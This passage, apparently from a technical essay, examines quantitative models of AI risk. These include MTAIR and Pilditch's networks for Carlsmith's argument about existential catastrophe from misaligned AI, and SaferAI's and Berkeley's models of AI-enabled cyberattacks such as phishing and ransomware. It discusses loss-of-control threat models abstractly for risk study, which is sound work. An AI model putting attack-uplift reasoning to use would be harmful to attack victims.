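Expert-built models of AI risk usually have much larger probabilities than reactor models. The probabilities of the steps in Carlsmith's argument range from 40% to 95%, far above the 1% guideline, so adding up cut set probabilities could greatly overstate the risk if many pathways shared such steps. The AI risk models are also much smaller. Exact inference can easily handle the 23-variable network based on his report, so no cutoff is needed.

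The beta-factor model carries over more easily, but experts would have to estimate β by judgement, because nobody has long failure records for safeguards against AI catastrophes. With three safeguards that each fail with probability 0.01, the probability that all three fail is about 0.0001 if β is 1%, 0.001 if it is 10%, and 0.005 if it is 50%. This probability is almost proportional to β, so it is more useful for the experts to study what the safeguards have in common than to refine the estimate for each one.

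The experts also need to know that β covers only failures from causes that disable every safeguard. A cause that only makes failures more likely adds much less to the chance that all the safeguards fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards fails with a probability of 0.03 in a race and 0.0014 otherwise, which keeps the overall probability at about 0.01. All three then fail together about eight times in a million, compared with a thousand times in a million if β is 10%. An expert who attributed a tenth of failures to the race and reported that as β would make the risk more than 100 times too high.

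Disagreement between experts can also make a cutoff discard the wrong combinations. For the optimist and the pessimist from earlier, multiplying the averaged steps gave 0.016, while the linear pool gave 0.131. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove the chain if applied to the product but keep it if applied to the pool. An analyst who uses a cutoff at all should apply it to each cut set's pooled probability, not to the product of the averaged steps.

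Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement for individual steps when the experts had relevant experience, and compared it to the accuracy of betting odds in horse racing. They wanted extra caution where there was no experience, as with the failure of a reactor's pressure vessel. Experts have little or no experience with many of the steps in an AI catastrophe. Where data were inadequate, the review recommended using the trees to map the accident sequences and bounding the probabilities, without pressure to give precise figures. In the example, both cut sets contain F, so a response that never failed would block both pathways, whatever probabilities the experts gave.

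## How published AI risk models combine their parts

Published models of AI risk are far smaller than the nuclear industry's plant models, and their builders rarely need cutoffs, link removal or other shortcuts to compute a result. The models can still lose important dependencies earlier, when the builders decide what to ask the experts and how to combine their answers.

### Three models of Carlsmith's argument

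The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project built an interactive version of Carlsmith's six-step argument in Analytica, a program for drawing quantitative models as diagrams. The model has about 150 objects, but at its core it still multiplies six probabilities. Users can enter their own numbers or choose those of Carlsmith or the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked for estimates.

To represent disagreement among reviewers, MTAIR fits a distribution to their answers for each step, then samples the six steps independently, as Bates did. MTAIR's developers accept that the estimates for different steps are probably correlated. Multiplying each reviewer's own six answers gives a median of 9.15%, but about half of MTAIR's sampled results are below 1%. Independent sampling probably explains part of that gap, although the shape of the fitted distributions also matters.

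MTAIR also shows why greater uncertainty can seem to make the world safer, as it did in Bates's essay. As the user widens the distributions, the median falls from Carlsmith's 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four possible products are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. Their mean is 0.25, the same as if both probabilities were 0.5, but their median is only 0.09. If survival required the two steps, the same numbers would give a mean risk of 0.75 and a median of 0.91. The median is therefore below the mean when the modeller lists conditions for catastrophe and above it when they list conditions for survival.

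MTAIR lets users mix this result with broader considerations, such as the record of past predictions of human extinction, the record of long-range forecasts, and the analogy with a new species displacing an old one. Users set a weight for each. These considerations overlap, since a poor record of predicting extinction is partly a poor record of forecasting, and users can account for the overlap only through the weights.

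Some dependencies are hidden inside single steps. Researchers discussing the model at a workshop noticed that the step about alignment being difficult covers very different worlds. In some of them, careful developers already have safe systems that could help with defence, while in others every advanced system is dangerous. Anyone estimating the next step has to average over these worlds mentally. Adding a variable for whether safe systems exist would let them make a separate estimate for each world.

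Pilditch, a specialist in modelling complex inference, modelled the same risk with a Bayesian network, in which a variable can have several causes and several effects. Its inputs come mostly from published estimates by AI experts and other forecasters. Pilditch combined the network with simulation and estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 1.68% by 2070 (plus or minus 1.25 percentage points) and 6.53% by 2100 (plus or minus 4.32). If somebody has built artificial general intelligence by 2070, the estimates are 5.32% and 11.22%.

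Pilditch's main argument is that a chain leaves out shared causes. In one of his illustrations, the incentive to build advanced AI affects both whether anyone builds it and whether they deploy it. He uses a probability of 0.3 that building it is feasible and 0.6 that the incentive is strong. If it is feasible, he puts the probability that somebody builds it at 0.9 with a strong incentive and 0.05 without one. Suppose we add that the builder deploys it with a probability of 0.8 given a strong incentive and 0.2 without one. The probability that somebody builds and deploys it is then 0.131, but multiplying the overall probabilities of the two steps, 0.168 and 0.56, gives 0.094.

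Pilditch also uses this example to argue that failing to break down a step causes errors. A simpler version, with no variable for the incentive, gives a probability of 0.24 that somebody builds the system, instead of 0.168. But the simpler version assumes that somebody builds a feasible system 80% of the time, whereas the detailed numbers imply 56%. Adding the variable reveals this inconsistency but doesn't show which figure is better. If the 80% had already accounted correctly for the incentive, adding the variable would not have changed the answer.

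AMTAIR, Meyer's software, can preserve any dependence that a written argument describes, but the probabilities are hard to obtain. Its version of Carlsmith's report has 23 variables and 29 links. If every variable is yes-or-no, the network needs at least 59 probabilities, while Carlsmith's main argument states six. Most of the others have to be inferred from his wording, so the completed tables are not a reliable record of his opinions.

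### The Berkeley network for phishing

AI companies' safety policies usually define dangerous cyber capabilities in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an attacker. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that Bayesian networks could turn these definitions into measurable probabilities. They illustrate the idea with a network for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain information or access.

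The network links factors on the attacker's side, such as how well an AI system writes, to defences such as email filters. Its final variable is whether an employee opens a malicious email. It illustrates structure and does not produce a risk estimate. In principle, it would keep the dependencies between attack and defence, and an analyst could use it to reason backwards from an incident to its likely causes.

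Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each expert opinion as if it were a number of observations. If an expert thinks a filter misses 10% of malicious emails, and the analyst weights this opinion as 20 observations, it counts as two misses in 20 emails. If the filter then misses nine of 30 malicious emails in a test, the updated estimate is 11 out of 50, or 22%.

Much of the evidence comes from separate measurements, which leaves the dependence between them unknown. In one study that the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated AI system, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. A language model also detected 97.25% of phishing messages in that study with no false alarms. If detection and persuasiveness were independent, about 1.5% of messages would both escape detection and get a click. But the messages hardest to detect may also be the most convincing.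 Based on these two figures alone, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 2.75%, so the network would have to include a measurement of how often people click on messages that the detector misses.

Forward sampling is a form of Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling), and it can use experts' probabilities as easily as historical frequencies. SaferAI's models combine networks and Monte Carlo simulation in this way. The paper is therefore misleading when it presents networks as an alternative to Monte Carlo simulation, which it says typically needs historical data.

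### SaferAI's nine cyber models

The most fully developed of these models come from SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the model calculates the expected annual damage in dollars:

damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

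The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack. The steps are tactics from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, so no model has more than 14 steps. A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack. Where an attacker could use several techniques within a tactic, the model combines them with an "and", an "or" or a choice of one.

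The baseline numbers describe attacks without useful help from AI and come from incident data, case studies and expert review. The experts then estimate how each number would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on one of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 competition-style security exercises) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). The models assume that no effective safeguards keep attackers from using the system's full abilities.

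Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. They worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. It has ten uncertain factors, and each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then answered again.

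For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where human estimates were available for comparison, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human estimates.

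Because the model multiplies its factors, such gaps compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success were each 70% lower, total damage would be 97% lower. The largest gap between the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total risk was more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, although they were told it could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts made odd judgements too. One gave an estimate a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

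In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease arose because their uncertainty ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

For quantities, the models use a distribution whose mean is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a and b are the lowest and highest values and m is the most likely one. Narrowing the range can therefore lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. For example, a baseline with a most likely value of 2 and a range of 1 to 15 has a mean of 4. An estimate with a most likely value of 2.5 and a range of 1.5 to 3.5 has a mean of 2.5. The apparent decrease in risk would come from the missing upper tail.

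### Which dependencies survive the sampling

To calculate total damage, the computer sets the benchmark scores and picks one expert at random. It draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. The result is an equal-weight linear pool. Unlike Bates's simulation, this method never combines one expert's pessimism about one factor with another expert's optimism about another.

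Dependence within one expert's opinions is harder to keep, because the questionnaire asks for a separate range for each factor. Suppose an expert thinks each of the four factors in the damage formula is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 times its mean. The expert would give the same four ranges whether the factors vary independently or together, but expected damage would differ. If they vary independently, it is the product of the four means. If they are all high or all low together, perhaps because they all depend on how well law enforcement keeps up, it is 2.6 times as high.

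The benchmark scores act as shared causes, since a more capable AI system can help with many steps. This works well when the analyst enters known scores. Someone forecasting the risk from a future system has to sample the two scores jointly, because a system that does well on one benchmark will probably do well on the other. Suppose one step depends on Cybench and another on BountyBench, and each succeeds with probability 0.6 if its score is high and 0.2 if it is low. If the system is equally likely to score high on both or low on both, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.20. Sampling the scores independently would give 0.16.

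The rules for combining techniques within a tactic also assume independence. Suppose half of all targets have weak defences, and two techniques each work 60% of the time against those targets, independently of each other, and never against the rest. Each technique then has an overall success rate of 30%. If the attacker needs only one technique to work, the independence formula gives a success probability of 0.51, but the true value is 0.42. If the attacker needs both, the formula gives 0.09, but the true value is 0.18. As in the example network, ignoring the shared cause overestimates the chance that at least one technique works and underestimates the chance that both do.

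The nine scenarios remain separate models. An analyst can add their expected damages even if the scenarios are dependent, as long as no attack is counted in more than one. But dependence affects the probability that total damage exceeds a given amount, since a single advance in AI could make all nine worse in the same year. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers may prefer such probabilities to expected values. They also say that their method probably handles rare, extreme losses poorly.

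### Is the previous step enough?

For each tactic, SaferAI asks the experts for the probability of success given the benchmark score and success at the previous tactic. The chain rule requires the probability given success at all earlier tactics. Murray and colleagues argue that the two probabilities are equivalent here, because the whole attack fails if any tactic does.

That argument doesn't work in general. Suppose an attack has three necessary steps. The first two are independent, each with a 0.5 probability of success, and the third succeeds exactly when the first does. The attack succeeds whenever the first two steps do, so its true probability is 0.25. But the third step is independent of the second, so its probability given only that the second succeeded is 0.5. The shortcut therefore gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, half the true value, even though any single failure defeats the attack.

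The shortcut can also overestimate the attack's chance of success. If the third step succeeds exactly when the first one fails, the attack can never succeed, but the shortcut still gives a probability of 0.125. When a shared cause makes every step more likely to succeed, the shortcut captures only some of the dependence between the steps.

| Case | True probability that all steps succeed | Given the previous step only | Assuming independence |
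|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, misuse and a failed response in the example network | 0.00121 | 0.00107 | 0.00033 |
| Six steps, all with probability 0.8 or all with 0.2 | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| Fourteen such steps | 0.0220 | 0.0033 | 0.00006 |

In the last two rows, every step has the same chance of success, which is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2 depending on a hidden cause, such as whether the target's defences are weak or strong. Each success is further evidence that the defences are weak. The shortcut takes into account only the most recent success, so its error grows with the length of the chain. With 14 steps, its answer is less than a sixth of the correct probability.

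The shortcut is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones, as when an attacker cannot attempt a step until everything before it has worked. The shortcut is also exact if the chance of success at each step depends only on the result of the step just before it. But Murray and colleagues explain that their list of tactics need not follow the order of a real attack, and that an attacker may use the same tactic at several points. Success at one item on the list therefore doesn't guarantee success at the items above it.

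Conditioning on the benchmark score removes only the dependence between steps that comes from the AI system's ability. The target's defences and the attacker's skill can still make the steps dependent on each other.

The error may be smaller than these examples suggest, because an expert who hears that the previous step has succeeded may imagine an attack that has gone well so far, and so account for all the earlier successes. The safest solution is still to change the question to "given that every step listed so far has succeeded". This doesn't require more answers, because each step still needs only one probability for each benchmark level. Carlsmith's six probabilities already have this form.

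Even with that change, the network could answer only some questions. Murray and colleagues state that it "cannot be used for arbitrary inference", such as finding the probability of success at one tactic given success at another. The experts never say what would happen after a failure. If the steps are strictly sequential, an analyst can still estimate where attacks will stop. For example, if two steps have success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, 20% of attacks stop at the first and 40% at the second. But the network can't show whether an attacker who failed at one step would have succeeded at a later one, which matters to a defender deciding whether a second barrier adds protection. The backward reasoning that Jackson and colleagues want from a network requires these missing probabilities.

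### Elicitation takes longer than computation

Computing time does not limit these models, because a computer can draw ten factors a million times in seconds. If each expert's factors vary independently, expected damage can be calculated without sampling, by multiplying the means of each expert's factors and averaging the nine products. Sampling is still useful for showing the spread of possible damage.

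Collecting the experts' estimates takes far longer than computing with them. Murray and colleagues say this requires weeks or months of part-time work from highly skilled people. To save effort, they left out any factor whose baseline probability was already at least 85%. Making every factor depend on both benchmarks would raise the number of combinations from 5 to 25 and the number of estimates per expert from 50 to 250, but it would barely increase the computing time.

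The same limit shaped the structure of the models. SaferAI considered attack trees, which resemble fault trees and show the different routes an attacker could take through a particular computer network. Murray and colleagues rejected them because no single network represents all the targets, data on individual networks are scarce, and experts might not be able to estimate all the probabilities. They also feared that specifying so many dependencies would fit the model too closely to the little evidence available. None of these reasons concerns the difficulty of inference.

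Their network has fewer variables because the experts do part of the aggregation in their heads, where nobody can check it. If an attack uses one tactic several times, the expert has to imagine each use, account for an early success making later attempts easier, and give a single probability for all of them.

Jackson and colleagues also expect finding numbers for the variables to be the most labour-intensive part of building a network. In their experience with small trial models, reports from industry, government and universities contain enough information, but extracting and combining it takes a lot of work. They expect researchers in the near term to build small and medium-sized networks for narrow questions.

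If simulated experts become reliable, modellers could use language models to fill in thousands of table entries with little effort, which would let them build detailed attack trees and include many more shared causes. Exact inference might then become too slow, and the approximations in the earlier sections would be necessary. For now, though, human and simulated estimates differ by much more than the errors of most of those approximations.

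### Checking whether the numbers are right

Agreement between simulated and human experts shows that a language model can reproduce human judgement, but the human estimates could all be wrong. The researchers tested whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as one might expect if they recognised that informed colleagues disagreed with them. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts apparently made little allowance for disagreement, although this test doesn't show who was closer to the truth.

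Even the baseline is hard to check. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims may hide successful attacks or never detect them, so the data are a poor basis for estimating how often each step works. Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether such a network's structure matches established accounts of attacks, whether its outputs agree with other measures of risk, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents from earlier data. The last test is the most demanding, and no comparable test exists for models of human extinction risk.

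In SaferAI's companion paper on method, Murray and colleagues argue that sampling from experts' ranges lets modelers reach high-confidence conclusions about total risk. They contrast this with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims, each 99% certain, the argument is only about 90% certain. A range can be more informative than a single claim of safety, but the final range can be too narrow if the experts' ranges are too narrow or the model leaves out a dependence.

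### Whether the probabilities should inform policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical theory. Neither approach works for human extinction by AI, because there are no comparable past cases and no established theory. This leaves subjective judgement, and a forecaster's success on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

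Under the Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, a forecaster could, for example, overstate rare risks a hundredfold and still have an excellent record. The score penalises a forecast by the square of its error. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost none. Over 100 such questions, the total difference is about 0.01, the same as the penalty for a single 10% forecast of something that didn't happen.

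This objection applies strongly to the models of Carlsmith's argument, and MTAIR's developers concede much of it. They observe that two experts on AI risk may answer the same question with 15% and 80%, a gap that would be unusual between two weather forecasters. They doubt that anyone could defend a decision that relied on one average of such answers, so their model shows the whole spread of opinion.

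The objection is weaker for cybercrime, which causes measurable losses every year. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its builders know the model needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. But the experts' estimates for AI systems more capable than any that existed at the time had no track record either, and attackers and defenders may both have changed their methods by the time such systems arrive.

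The modellers also reply that explicit numbers show where experts disagree. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may disagree about the number of attackers, the chance of success or the damage, and they would need different evidence to settle each disagreement. This is a good reason to build models, but it doesn't make the final probability accurate enough for every use. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at present.

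How accurate a risk estimate must be depends on how a policy uses it. A regulator might restrict an AI system if experts are 90% confident that its expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. With a tenfold gap between human and simulated experts, one group's estimate could be $3 billion and the other's $300 million, so the decision would depend on which group the regulator asked. Aviation regulators can require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours partly because engineers can test components and learn from millions of flights. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, so that the policies don't rely on such a threshold.

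Murray and colleagues consider their results more useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which defences to prioritise. An error that multiplies every option's risk by the same number would leave the ranking unchanged. But in a model that multiplies independent factors, halving any one of them halves the expected damage, so the best defence is the one that reduces its factor by the largest proportion for its cost. SaferAI's experts estimated how AI would help attackers, and the models don't yet include how defenders would respond, so someone still has to estimate how much each defence would reduce its factor.
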